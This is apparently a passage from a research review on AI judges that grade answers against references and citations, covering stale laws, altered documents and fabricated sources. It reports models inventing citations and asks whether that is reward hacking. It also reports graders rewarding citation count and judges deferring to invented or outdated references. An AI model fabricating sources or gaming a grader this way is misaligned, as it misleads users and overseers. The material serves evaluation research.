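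Lee and colleagues' own table contradicts their conclusion that the weakness is a fundamental limitation of AI judges and persists in more capable ones. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, while GPT-4o lost up to 48.7. The Qwen models allow a closer comparison because each size comes in a version that reasons first and a version that doesn't. At 30 billion parameters, the reasoning version cut the gap on SciQ from 49.3 points to 13.8. At 4 billion, it hardly helped on SciQ, though it helped on the other datasets. The results do support the narrower claim that making a model bigger without adding reasoning did not reduce the gap.

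Lee and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with prompts, which they tested only on GPT-4o, and the results are less bleak than their conclusion. Telling the model to base its verdict solely on the reference lowered the random-swap gap on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1. Worked examples with swapped references left the gap at 49.2, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 66.2. In all 50 cases the researchers read where this reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, the judge had explicitly rejected the reference in favor of its own knowledge.

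With plausible swaps, step-by-step reasoning helped on every dataset. It cut GPT-4o's gap from 10.9 points to 2.3 on PopQA and from 8.4 to 2.1 on FreshQA, although a 17.8-point gap remained on SciQ. Plausible swaps are the better model of a rule change because a new form requirement for tenants is believable, unlike a reference that names Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy. A developer might well want to know when a judge refuses to grade by the Russell reference, even though the refusal violates the judge's instructions.

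More recent judges still show a slight preference for content they believe. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine models turn short lists of facts into sentences. Some lists were true and others contained false facts. Judges then scored how faithfully the sentences followed the lists, from 1 to 5, so the truth of the facts should not have affected the scores. On a sample that people also scored, the judge Kimi K3 gave higher scores than people did, by 0.35 points when the facts were true and by 0.16 when they were false.

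A difference of 0.19 points is small, but it can be larger than the effect a developer wants to measure. Kimi K3 scored sentences about false facts 0.05 points lower than sentences about true ones. The difference was 0.18 when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview graded the same sentences. Kochelka and colleagues trusted Kimi's figure because DeepSeek agreed with people much less on answers that had not been used to tune the prompt.

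Having a judge answer the question itself before grading is a popular way to improve judges, but it can make this error more likely. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), the judge used its own answer as a reference. It got better at spotting wrong answers when its own answer was right, but graded worse when its own answer was wrong, because it penalized correct answers that differed from it. A judge that writes an answer first should base it on the retrieved text.

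### Models that follow a wrong text

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, measured the opposite error. They built LEGAL-LINK-EU, a set of 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. The documents date from 1953 to 2025. Seven models answered each question from memory, then with the two correct documents, and then with altered versions of them. The models answered questions instead of grading answers, so the results apply to judges only indirectly.

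One question, about two fishing regulations from 1983, asks which rules covered catches of saithe and herring on 30 December that year. The newer regulation replaced the rules for saithe only, and herring stayed under an earlier one. The altered version adds the word "UNIFORM" to the title and a clause saying that the regulation replaces all temporary arrangements. It also moves the herring provisions somewhere less obvious. It never states the wrong answer outright, but a reader would conclude that the newer regulation covered both fish.

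GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answered 62.6% of the questions correctly from memory, 92.5% with the correct documents and 13.4% with the altered ones. Guessing would score 25%, so the altered documents led the model to particular wrong answers. It must have switched from a right answer to a wrong one on at least 49.2% of all the questions, or nearly four-fifths of those it had answered correctly from memory.

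Molfetta and colleagues summarize such results in two indices. With M for accuracy from memory, T for accuracy with the true text and A for accuracy with the altered text, all from 0 to 1, the parametric override index is:

override = 1 − (M − A) / (1 − A) = (1 − M) / (1 − A)

The citation sycophancy index puts T in the place of M:

sycophancy = 1 − (T − A) / (1 − A) = (1 − T) / (1 − A)

A low value on either index means that the model gave way more, despite the indices' names. For GPT-OSS 120B, the override index is 0.374 / 0.866, or 0.43, and the sycophancy index is 0.075 / 0.866, or 0.09.

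The simplified forms on the right show that each index is one error rate divided by another, so a model can get a "worse" (lower) sycophancy index by scoring higher with correct text. GPT-OSS 20B and 120B had similarly poor scores with altered text, 13.7% and 13.4%. The larger model's index is lower, 0.09 against 0.13, almost entirely because it scored 92.5% instead of 88.4% with correct text. Molfetta and colleagues interpret the falling index as a sign that larger models resist misleading text less, but the raw scores with altered text give that claim little support. Qwen3 8B did slightly better than Qwen3 4B, and of the two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama scored 32% and Qwen 20%.

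### Law and medicine compared

Molfetta and colleagues also argue that models are more easily misled in law, where authority decides what is true, than in medicine, where facts are stable. For comparison, they tested the same models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with supporting passages written by another model and with altered versions of those passages.

| Model | Law, memory | Law, correct text | Law, altered text | Medicine, memory | Medicine, correct text | Medicine, altered text |
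|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 64.1% | 67.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 67.3% | 68.1% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |
| Mistral 3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 67.6% | 68.8% | 13.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 80.7% | 82.9% | 51.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
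| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |

With altered text, four of the seven models scored lower in medicine than in law. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 86.9% to 18.8% on the medical questions, so its strong medical knowledge did not prevent the drop. Only the two GPT-OSS models did clearly better in medicine. By the override index, all seven followed the altered text more in medicine than in law, partly because they had more correct answers to lose.

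Correct text, however, raised scores by 21 to 36 points in law and by at most three points in medicine. But the researchers wrote the legal questions from the documents they supplied, which isn't true of the medical ones. The evidence doesn't support giving medical judges less protection against wrong sources than legal judges.

A judge would rarely retrieve documents rewritten to mislead it, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast. The models were prompted to watch for misleading details, but they could check them only against memory. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

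### Judges given a false model solution

Better evidence about judges themselves comes from physics. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five models mark 1,151 answers to school and textbook questions. They marked with no solution, with the correct solution, and with a false solution containing errors such as a flipped sign or a figure ten times too large. The table shows the average difference between the models' marks and the human mark, as a share of the marks available.

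| Judge | No solution | Correct solution | False solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 13.1% | 8.3% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.0% | 6.5% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9.2% | 7.0% | 21.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 36.9% |
| Grok 4.1 | 11.2% | 10.1% | 38.4% |

Every judge did worse with a false solution than with none. Many of the errors were answers that deserved full marks but got almost none because they differed from the false solution. The judges' marks without a solution suggest that they could often have caught these errors by working the problem themselves. But the prompt required them to compare the answer with the solution, mark strictly, and return a mark without writing out any reasoning. The judges still ranked answers fairly well, with Gemini's rank correlation with people falling only from 0.85 to 0.74, but this is little help when the grade is pass or fail.

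Lee and colleagues ran much the same experiment as Yeadon and colleagues. Both gave judges false references, but they scored the results in opposite ways. GPT-5 passed at least 98.5% of the answers that matched a false reference, and Lee and colleagues counted this as correct. When GPT-5.2 followed a false solution, Yeadon and colleagues counted it as an error. Together, the results suggest that recent judges tend to follow the reference. This is good if someone has kept the reference current, but if it is out of date, the judge will apply the old rule more reliably than GPT-4o would have.

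Adding the current statute to the prompt may not correct a judge's grading. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges checked summaries for errors. A judge given both the source article and a reference summary appeared to rely mainly on the reference, although it was a poor guide on this task. Judges reached a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on right and wrong items) of 0.769 with only the article and 0.552 with only the reference, which was about the same as with neither. On 500 question-and-answer pairs, however, the reference was more useful than the background text, and adding it to that text improved grading.

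Retrieved facts can still outweigh a poor reference if the judge isn't required to follow it. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) looked at 26 answers that the dataset's reference-based labels marked wrong but people found correct. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. The sample is small, and the dataset's faulty references were mostly incomplete rather than outdated. If a rule may have changed, it is probably safer to leave an undated reference answer out of the prompt.

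### Real rules that changed

The false references and altered documents in these experiments were invented. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, used 317 real reversals instead, of which 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One is the US Supreme Court's decision in 2024 to end *Chevron* deference, the doctrine that courts should defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The researchers counted an answer as "poisoned" if a model got it right without any document and wrong after seeing an outdated one:

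poisoning rate = answers that turned wrong / answers that were right without the document

The "document" was a single line giving a year and the old recommendation. On the medical questions, a neutral line of this kind caused Llama 3.1 8B to change 30% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and Qwen2.5 7B to change 37%. When the prompt also included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's own knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

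The lower rates better measure excessive trust, because a model that obeys an instruction to follow the document is doing what the developer asked. This matters for the paper's most striking figures. Llama 3.1 70B lost 91% of its correct medical answers, but it had been told to follow the document. GPT-5.5 lost 74 of 83, probably under the same instruction. It lost fewer in law (12 of 46) and software (2 of 18).

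When told to follow current documents, every model tested gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions, including those it had answered wrongly from memory. A developer who can guarantee that the texts are current should therefore tell the judge to follow them. But the same instruction roughly doubles the harm done by an outdated text.

#### Telling the model when a rule stopped applying

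Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models could work out on their own that a text no longer applied. They took 50 reversals with a known end date and showed four models the old recommendation with its source date. They set each question once before the change, when the old answer was right, and once after it, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The table shows the drop, in percentage points, in how often each model chose the old answer when the question was set after the change instead of before it. A perfect score is 100.

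| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

When the prompt gave only publication dates, even the larger models hardly changed their answers. When it also stated when the old recommendation stopped applying, they switched almost every time. The smaller models improved much less. The prompt should therefore give the judge the start and end dates of each version of a rule, because a publication date of 2019 doesn't show whether the rule still applied in 2025.

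Stating the dates is less useful when the developer knows the end date, because a date filter can be used instead. It is more useful when the prompt has to contain several versions, for instance because of a transitional provision. Ranking newer documents higher was a weaker safeguard. It lowered the poisoning rate by 5 to 10 points when the documents' dates were right, but it never selected the current document when they were wrong.

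Recognizing that a text may be outdated was not enough to prevent errors either. In a separate prompt, Llama 3.1 8B called all 87 outdated medical recommendations superseded, but it still went wrong on 35 of the 53 questions the researchers followed up. It also called 39 of the 87 current recommendations superseded, so that label was weak evidence that a recommendation was outdated.

The most encouraging result for judges comes from Ahmed and colleagues, who gave GPT-4o both the current and the superseded answer and asked which one a response matched. GPT-4o had done badly with false references, but on 200 responses that people had also labelled, it confused current with superseded only twice. Most of its 15 disagreements with people concerned unclear responses. The questions differ from those in the swapped-reference test, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that judges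 are better at identifying which rule an answer follows than at marking an answer correct when it contradicts what they learned in training.

### What decides which error occurs

The strength of the judge's memory matters, though some of the evidence for this is ambiguous. On FreshQA, Lee and colleagues found smaller gaps for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change. A judge may therefore accept this year's tax threshold more readily than a change to a rule that stood for decades. They also found larger gaps when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. That could reflect strong memories, or a false answer could simply be easier to spot when it names someone famous, such as Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) summarizes earlier research suggesting that a subject's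 prominence in the training data and how firmly the text asserts its claim also matter.

Another test by Lee and colleagues suggests that conflict with a judge's memory is not enough on its own to make it grade badly. For questions where the judge's own answer differed from the true reference, they made the judge's answer the new reference, and the gap almost disappeared. They take this as proof that judges grade well when the reference fits their memory. But the true reference contradicted the judge's memory in that test, and judges graded about as well with it. The judge had got these questions wrong, so its memory was probably weak, and the true answer was at least plausible. Judges seem to accept a plausible reference readily when their memory is weak.

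Plausibility helps a judge accept a new rule, as the smaller gaps with plausible swaps suggest, but it equally makes the judge more likely to accept an outdated rule over the correct one it remembers. A superseded statute is about as plausible as a wrong source can be, since it is official, well drafted and was once correct.

The label on the text also matters. In the medical tests by Ahmed and colleagues, calling a document "most current" raised Qwen2.5 7B's poisoning rate from 37% to 61% when the prompt had no instruction to follow the document. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 30% to 34%, which was too small a change to distinguish from chance. The heading "model solution" may have had a similar effect on the physics judges.

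Newer models seem to follow references more often than older ones. GPT-4o and the older open models often overruled a reference, while GPT-5 and the physics judges mostly followed it. This comparison is at best suggestive, because the studies used different questions and prompts. If the trend is real, developers of grounded judges should now worry more about outdated sources than about judges that ignore good ones.

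### An experiment that could separate the causes

No experiment has yet varied these causes together on AI judges. Such an experiment could start with rules that changed on a known date, and experts would confirm that the old and new versions lead to opposite grades. Researchers would first ask each judge about every rule several times without a source, to find out which version it remembers and how consistently.

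The judge would then receive either the old or the new text and grade two answers, one following each version. Half of the questions would be set before the change and half after it, so that each text was valid half the time. The label would also vary between none, "official text", a publication date and a full validity period. The main measure would be:

selectivity = share of grades that follow the text when it is valid − share that follow it when it is not

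A judge would score zero if it always believed the text or always used the same remembered rule. To score well, it would have to work out which text applied. Comparing firmly and weakly remembered rules would show the effect of memory. A few invented rules, some believable and some absurd, would show the effect of plausibility. The researchers could use pairs like the Qwen models to separate the effect of reasoning from that of model size, and test successive models from one developer to compare generations.

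With 200 rules, two texts, two dates, four labels and two answers, each judge would give 6,400 grades. At the price of SAGE with GPT-4o-mini, this would cost less than $30 per judge. The experts would be the main expense. If they accepted machine-written questions at the same rate as the experts who worked with Prior and colleagues, they would have to review about 450 drafts to get 200 usable rules.

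## Checking the citations in the answer being graded

Graded answers often cite sources. A model that calls the tenant's objection void might add "Section 574b, German Civil Code", and a judge might take the section number as proof that the law requires a signature. Even a judge that looks up the law has to decide how much to trust such a citation, because references can make a wrong answer look better researched than a right one that cites nothing.

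### Four questions for each citation

A judge can check a citation by asking four questions in order:

1. Existence: does the source exist?
2. Fidelity: does it say what the answer reports?
3. Applicability: does it support the claim for which the answer cites it?
4. Date: was it in force on the relevant date?

A citation to a source that doesn't exist is fabricated. A citation to a real source that doesn't support the claim is misgrounded.

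*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies the checks for existence, fidelity and applicability to AI-written research reports on Chinese law. One report cited an appeal judgment about a family's property agreement, case number (2021) Yue 06 Min Zhong 16937. According to the report, the court had treated a clause transferring a land-use right as a gift contract. The judgment exists and concerns that clause, but the gift argument came from one of the parties, and the court rejected it because the clause could not be separated from the rest of the agreement. An AI judge that checked only the case number would accept the citation, even though the court decided the opposite of what the report claimed.

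Another report cited Article 186 of China's Contract Law for the claim that a gift of real estate in a divorce agreement is exempt from the ordinary right to revoke gifts. The article exists, but the citation fails on applicability. Article 186 lets a donor revoke a gift before the property changes hands, and its few exceptions, such as notarized gifts, don't include divorce agreements. The citation would also fail on date for a gift made after 1 January 2021, when China's Civil Code replaced the Contract Law.

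A stale citation can pass every check except whether the cited version applied on the relevant date. Suppose an answer about the email of 20 February 2025 cites Section 574b for the signature requirement. The section exists, its old version contained the requirement, and the requirement would make the objection void, but that version no longer applied when the email was sent. A judge that compares the answer only with the current text will mistake this for a misquotation. It should first work out which version the answer relies on and then check when that version applied, a step that the judges tested by Shah and colleagues often got wrong when the amendment record had gaps.

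### How often models invent sources

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) measured how often models invent sources and tested whether a careless grader would reward them for it. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. If a grader favors answers that look well sourced without checking the sources, an invented citation scores as well as a real one.

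Naboulsi wrote 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concern well-known works, a third concern real but obscure works, and a third have no correct citation. Twelve checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, answered every question. They came from the Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and OLMo 2 13B model families. Each family included a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and three copies from successive stages of post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant.

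Each checkpoint answered each question four times, once with each prompt. One prompt contained only the question, and another asked for at least two academic citations. A third told the model to admit uncertainty instead of guessing, and the last asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. This produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

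| Checkpoints | Question alone | Asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Length explains only part of the rise. When Naboulsi asked the post-trained checkpoints for a long answer but didn't mention citations, about 45% of answers contained a fabricated citation.

Only 5% to 21% of the base models' answers contained any citation, so their low figures are not evidence of honesty. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, including a base version of Qwen2.5 72B, whose rate rose from 48% to 72% when it was asked for citations. The rise among post-trained models is better supported, and it stayed about the same with the extra checkpoints.

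An answer counts as fabricated if it contains even one invented source, so a model that cites more has more chances to fail. Across fifteen checkpoints, the odds ratio comparing the effect of the request on post-trained and base models was 6.75, where 1 would mean no difference. Adjusting for the number of citations cut it to 2.28. But the request also increases the number of citations, so the adjustment doesn't cleanly separate citing more from inventing more.

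#### Is it reward hacking?

Fabrication on questions about obscure works, where a source exists but the model is unlikely to remember it, rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage of post-training. It rose no more steeply than on well-known works, although Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise it most on obscure ones. Most of the rise had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which models imitate example answers and receive no reward. This is evidence against the simple explanation that a reward taught the models to invent sources.

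In a separate test, Naboulsi checked whether a careless grader would favor the models that fabricate more. Naboulsi trained a simple scorer on four surface features: the number of citations, their formatting, the plausibility of the author names, and the plausibility of the publications. The scorer had no information about whether the sources existed. On 3,600 pairs of answers from a model family not used in its training, it scored the post-trained model's answer higher 86% of the time.

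Almost all of that preference came from the number of citations, not how realistic they looked. When both answers had equally many, the rate fell to 52%, and 856 of those 904 pairs were ties. The scorer also seems to have learned its preference from examples of post-trained and base answers, so the test shows that counting citations is enough to favor post-trained models, but not that the reward models used in practice count them.

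Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". Post-trained models follow instructions better than base models, and a model that follows an instruction to give sources when it can't look any up will invent some, whatever the reward was. Finding out whether the reward or better instruction-following causes the invented sources would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

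### From database lookup to searching judge

Checking so many citations required a system much like a grounded judge. It first looked up the citations in the databases Crossref, OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, PubMed and, for court decisions, CourtListener. This lookup labelled 22% of the citations real, 43% fabricated and 35% unverifiable.

An AI judge then examined the 31,980 citations that the lookup had not confirmed. It could run up to three web searches for each citation and open pages to settle doubts. A citation with the wrong year or a misspelt author still counted as real if the work existed. A citation counted as fabricated if it paired a real title with another paper's authors, or if its identifier worked but led to a different work. A fixed rule combined the results from the lookup and the judge.

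| Lookup | Judge | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Not consulted | Real |
| Fabricated or unverifiable | Real | Real |
| Fabricated or unverifiable | Fabricated | Fabricated |
| Fabricated or unverifiable | Unverifiable | The lookup's label |

The weakness of the last row is that a citation can keep the label "fabricated" merely because the databases don't list it, even when the judge finds no evidence either way.

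Naboulsi labelled 50 citations by hand without seeing the system's results. The lookup alone agreed with 46% of the labels, and the lookup and judge together agreed with 96%. But most of the citations were real, so calling all of them real would have scored 88%. On a harder set of 150 citations with more fabricated ones, the system was 72% accurate, compared with 55% for calling everything real.

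| How the system reached its label | Correct by hand check |
|---|---|
| The judge overturned the lookup and said "real" | 43 of 45 |
| The judge said "fabricated" | 48 of 60 |
| The lookup said "real" and the judge was not consulted | 12 of 20 |

The judge was rarely too lenient when it overturned the lookup, but a fifth of the citations it called fabricated were real. Even among the 20 citations that matched a database entry, eight were fabricated (bottom row). In some of these cases, the citation's identifier belongs to a real work other than the one the answer describes.

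Naboulsi therefore sent the judge 6,852 of the matched citations, choosing those that could change the label of a whole answer. The judge called 1,836 of them fabricated. With this correction, the headline result is that asking for citations raised the post-trained rate from 34% to 74%. Without it, the rate rose from 32% to 57%, so the size of the increase depends on a judge that makes mistakes. Naboulsi was also the only person who labelled citations by hand, so we don't know how often another reader would have agreed.

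All these figures measure only whether the cited sources exist. The judge was instructed not to assess whether a source supported the surrounding claim, and it never labelled a citation misgrounded. An answer could therefore pass the system's check and still misreport every source it cited.

### When the judge's search got worse

The judge's behavior changed as it worked through the citations. Naboulsi had not recorded the time of each verdict, but the order of the output file showed three periods.

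| Period | Citations | No checking reported | "Real" | "Fabricated" | "Unverifiable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 16,500 | 1.6% | 46.4% | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| Degraded | 7,500 | 12.9% | 37.1% | 49.1% | 13.8% |
| Recovered | 7,980 | 1.1% | 43.2% | 49.8% | 7.1% |

The mix of citations barely changed between periods, so the judge must have changed. The clearest sign is in the questions about well-known works, where many of the cited works exist. The judge confirmed 66% of the works cited there as real in the early period and 55% in the degraded one. Naboulsi concludes that the judge was failing to confirm real works and treats the fabrication rates from the degraded period as upper bounds.

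Skipped searches can't be the whole explanation, because the "fabricated" share still rose from 37% to 52% among citations that the judge reported checking. That share did not fall when the searching recovered. Naboulsi could not establish why.

Repeating 500 verdicts with identical prompts gives a partial answer. In the sample from the early period, 29 citations that the judge had called unverifiable became "fabricated" the second time. Much of the lasting shift may therefore come from the judge calling citations fabricated when it could not verify them. In the sample from the degraded period, only 3 of 112 "fabricated" verdicts changed to "real". Both verdicts could contain the same error, however, because the repeat took place after the search had recovered, when the judge was still calling just as many citations fabricated.

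The drift affects the comparison between prompts less than the absolute rates, because every period contained a similar mix of prompts. The main test found no clear sign that the drift affected some prompts more than others, but another test did find a difference for the prompt that invited uncertainty. A developer who runs a searching judge for weeks could catch drift like this early by regrading a fixed set of known citations every day and recording the time and searches behind each verdict.

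### Why a missing entry is not proof of fabrication

Databases don't list every real source. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) checked citations by ten models against Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Another model with web search then examined 75 of the unmatched citations and found that 8 were real. A judge that rejected every unmatched citation in that sample would have wrongly rejected about one in nine, or more if the second search also missed some real ones.

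The problem is worse in some fields, such as law and medicine. Academic indexes don't cover US case law, so Naboulsi's system labeled a court decision unverifiable rather than fabricated when CourtListener had no match. Medical papers are often behind paywalls. In the recheck of matched citations, the judge labeled 188 unverifiable, and its explanations for at least 45 of these mentioned that a site had blocked access.

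Web search can also make a legal citation look more reliable than it is. Naboulsi's judge stopped after one lookup for almost half of the legal citations, and it classified 90% of those as real. One lookup may confirm that a case with that name exists but not that the volume and page number are correct, and these could belong to another case.

When rules change, the most accurate citation may be the one most likely to be missing from the judge's reference collection. For example, a collection last updated in 2023 has no entry for the Bundestag's 2024 act on text form. A judge relying on that collection could treat the act as made up and prefer an answer that cites the old law.

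The judge therefore needs a separate verdict for sources it can't find, and it should label a citation "fabricated" only when it has positive evidence, such as an identifier that belongs to a different work. A source's absence also counts as evidence if the collection being searched is complete. For example, if the official Civil Code for the relevant date has no section with the cited number, the judge can safely reject the citation.

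Search access alone doesn't make models this careful. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with online search classified 100 references, half of them valid. They were right only 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. The best model, ERNIE, reached 56% by rejecting all 50 invalid references and 44 of the 50 valid ones. Naboulsi's judge did much better, but it had detailed rules for borderline cases and an instruction to call a citation unverifiable when the evidence was unclear.

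### Checking legal citations from memory

A judge that can't look anything up has only its memory of the sources. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models without lookup on 23,646 questions from 1,000 US court opinions. None scored above 7 out of 100 at naming the authorities that a court had relied on. The strictness of the task partly explains the low scores, since a model could name a relevant case that the court hadn't cited. But for 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of low-scoring answers on the recall and case-matching tasks still named a specific case or citation instead of declining to answer.

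Scores were much higher when the models checked citations they were given. The scores ranged from 41 to 76 for finding and correcting errors in citations, and from 67 to 96 for deciding whether the right case was cited. Chen and colleagues conclude that verification is easier than recall.

However, the scores are weak evidence for trusting a judge's memory. On the case-checking task, Mistral 7B scored 96 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 91, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70. The small models are unlikely to know more US case law than Claude. A tendency to give one particular verdict, or a generous scoring rule, would better explain the ranking. The published scores don't separate catches from false alarms, so they can't confirm either explanation.

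Telling Qwen3 14B not to guess reduced the share of its failed answers that named a specific authority from 90% to 70%. The instruction did not make its citations more accurate. A judge given the same instruction might admit more often that it can't verify a source, but it would still need to look the source up to find out whether it exists.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

Once a judge has confirmed that a source exists, it still has to read it. Li and colleagues score each citation by multiplying the three checks:

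trust = E × F × A

E, F and A are the scores for existence, fidelity and applicability, and each is 0, 0.5 or 1. If a report cites a real article but omits an important condition from it and uses the article for a claim it only partly supports, the citation scores 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A report's trust score is the average of its citation scores. The benchmark has 72 research tasks.

Average trust across seven systems ranged from 0.72 to 0.91. The legal product Farui scored highest, even though its reports covered little of what the tasks asked for and its 360 citations of laws averaged only 0.66 for existence. This result shows a flaw in the measure, which gives a perfect score to any report without citations and counts every report equally, however many citations it has.

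Li and colleagues then gave one model, Qwen3.6 Plus, more search tools and had a language model revise some of the reports after their citations were checked.

| Setup | Citations of laws | Citations of cases | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 837 | 4 | 0.77 |
| Search of laws | 805 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Search of laws and cases | 849 | 146 | 0.74 |
| Search of laws, cases and the web | 814 | 73 | 0.74 |
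| Laws and cases, revised after an existence check | 751 | 104 | 0.81 |
| Laws and cases, revised after all three checks | 748 | 74 | 0.89 |

Access to real sources did not make the citations reliable. When the model could search for cases, it cited many more of them, and trust fell because models misuse court decisions more often than statutes. A judge shouldn't treat an answer's citations as sound just because the model had a search tool.

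The existence check removed most of the invented cases but did little about real cases that the report had misused. The published averages for fidelity and applicability fell after the check, probably because an invented case seems to get full marks for both by default, so removing it lowers the average. Checking existence, fidelity and applicability together raised trust further, but some of that gain came from using the same system to supply the feedback and score the revised reports.

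The benchmark's treatment of dates is less suitable for changing rules. A law that has expired or not yet taken effect gets half marks for existence. An answer that wrongly relies on a replaced law can therefore keep half its score, while an answer that correctly cites the same law for an earlier year can lose half. A judge could avoid both errors by adding a separate factor:

score = E × F × A × D

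D is 1 if the cited version was in force on the relevant date and 0 otherwise. E no longer depends on the law's current status.

#### How reliable are judgments of support?

A legal expert reviewed 837 of the automatic judgments in Li and colleagues' benchmark and gave the same score in about 94% of cases. That agreement is high, but the expert had helped write the rules that the judge followed. The figure also doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes were mostly lenient or strict, and leniency towards unwarranted claims is the bigger worry for a training reward.

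Biomedical citations give a rough idea of how much two judges can differ. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 read the title and abstract of each real paper that three models had cited. GLM-5.1 found that 15.9% of the papers did not support the claim, and Opus found 10.6%. Opus may have accepted a good many unsupported citations, GLM-5.1 may have rejected valid ones, or both. Both could also have missed support that appears only in the full text. GLM-5.1 judged that nearly half of the citations from two of the three models supported the claim only in part, so the results depend heavily on how a judge treats partial support.

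*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) treats any single judge's verdict on whether a source supports a claim as uncertain, because earlier tests found this task hard even for strong models. A strict grading rule can reduce leniency. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), the judge assesses a medical claim using only the exact words that the answer quotes from a guideline. If the quotation contradicts any part of the claim, the whole claim counts as contradicted. If the judge is unsure between two verdicts, it must choose the one that gives less credit.

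Such a judge would be well protected against its own outdated memory. But it would accept an accurate quotation from a guideline that has since been withdrawn, because nothing in the quotation shows that the advice has changed. To catch this, the judge would have to check a separate source to see whether the guideline is still current.

### Do citations sway models and judges?

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims, with and without citations. Some citations were real and others invented. The claims covered general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Another model, which had the correct answers, decided whether each response contained an error.

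Every model made more errors on true claims with an invented citation than on true claims with no citation. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 22 for Llama 3.1 8B, and was 20 for GPT-5.4 mini. Real citations also increased errors on true claims in six of the seven models. The effect was smallest for legal claims, and the journal's prestige made no consistent difference.

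The result doesn't fit well with Khurana and colleagues' explanation that reasoning failed under the pressure of authority. The citation was attached to the true claim, so a model that deferred to it would have been right. On false claims, invented citations reduced the errors of Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini by about 7 to 14 points. These models seem to have become less likely to accept any claim with a citation, which hurt when the claim was true. Two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made slightly more errors on false claims with invented citations, which looks more like deference.

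A judge might accept a wrong answer because of its references, or reject a right answer because one reference looks odd. Grading the claim and the citation separately is safer, because an answer can then lose credit for an invented source without being marked wrong about the rule.

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 500 pairs of right and wrong answers to factual questions. They added scholarly language and invented studies and institutions to the wrong answers and left the right ones plain. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer with an ordinary prompt, with a warning about the bias toward scholarly-sounding answers, and after criticizing its own first verdict.

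| Judge | Ordinary prompt | With a warning | After self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

With an ordinary prompt, Gemma did no better than guessing. The results don't include the same pairs without the added references, so they don't show how many of the errors the references caused. The questions come from TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers are often popular misconceptions, and a judge would get some of the questions wrong even without the references. But the warning raised accuracy by 12 to 24 points, which suggests that the references caused a large share of the errors.

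The warning corrected 62 of the 106 pairs that Claude first got wrong, while self-criticism corrected only 28. In its criticism, Claude typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still judged its verdict unbiased and kept it because the answer was relevant to the question.

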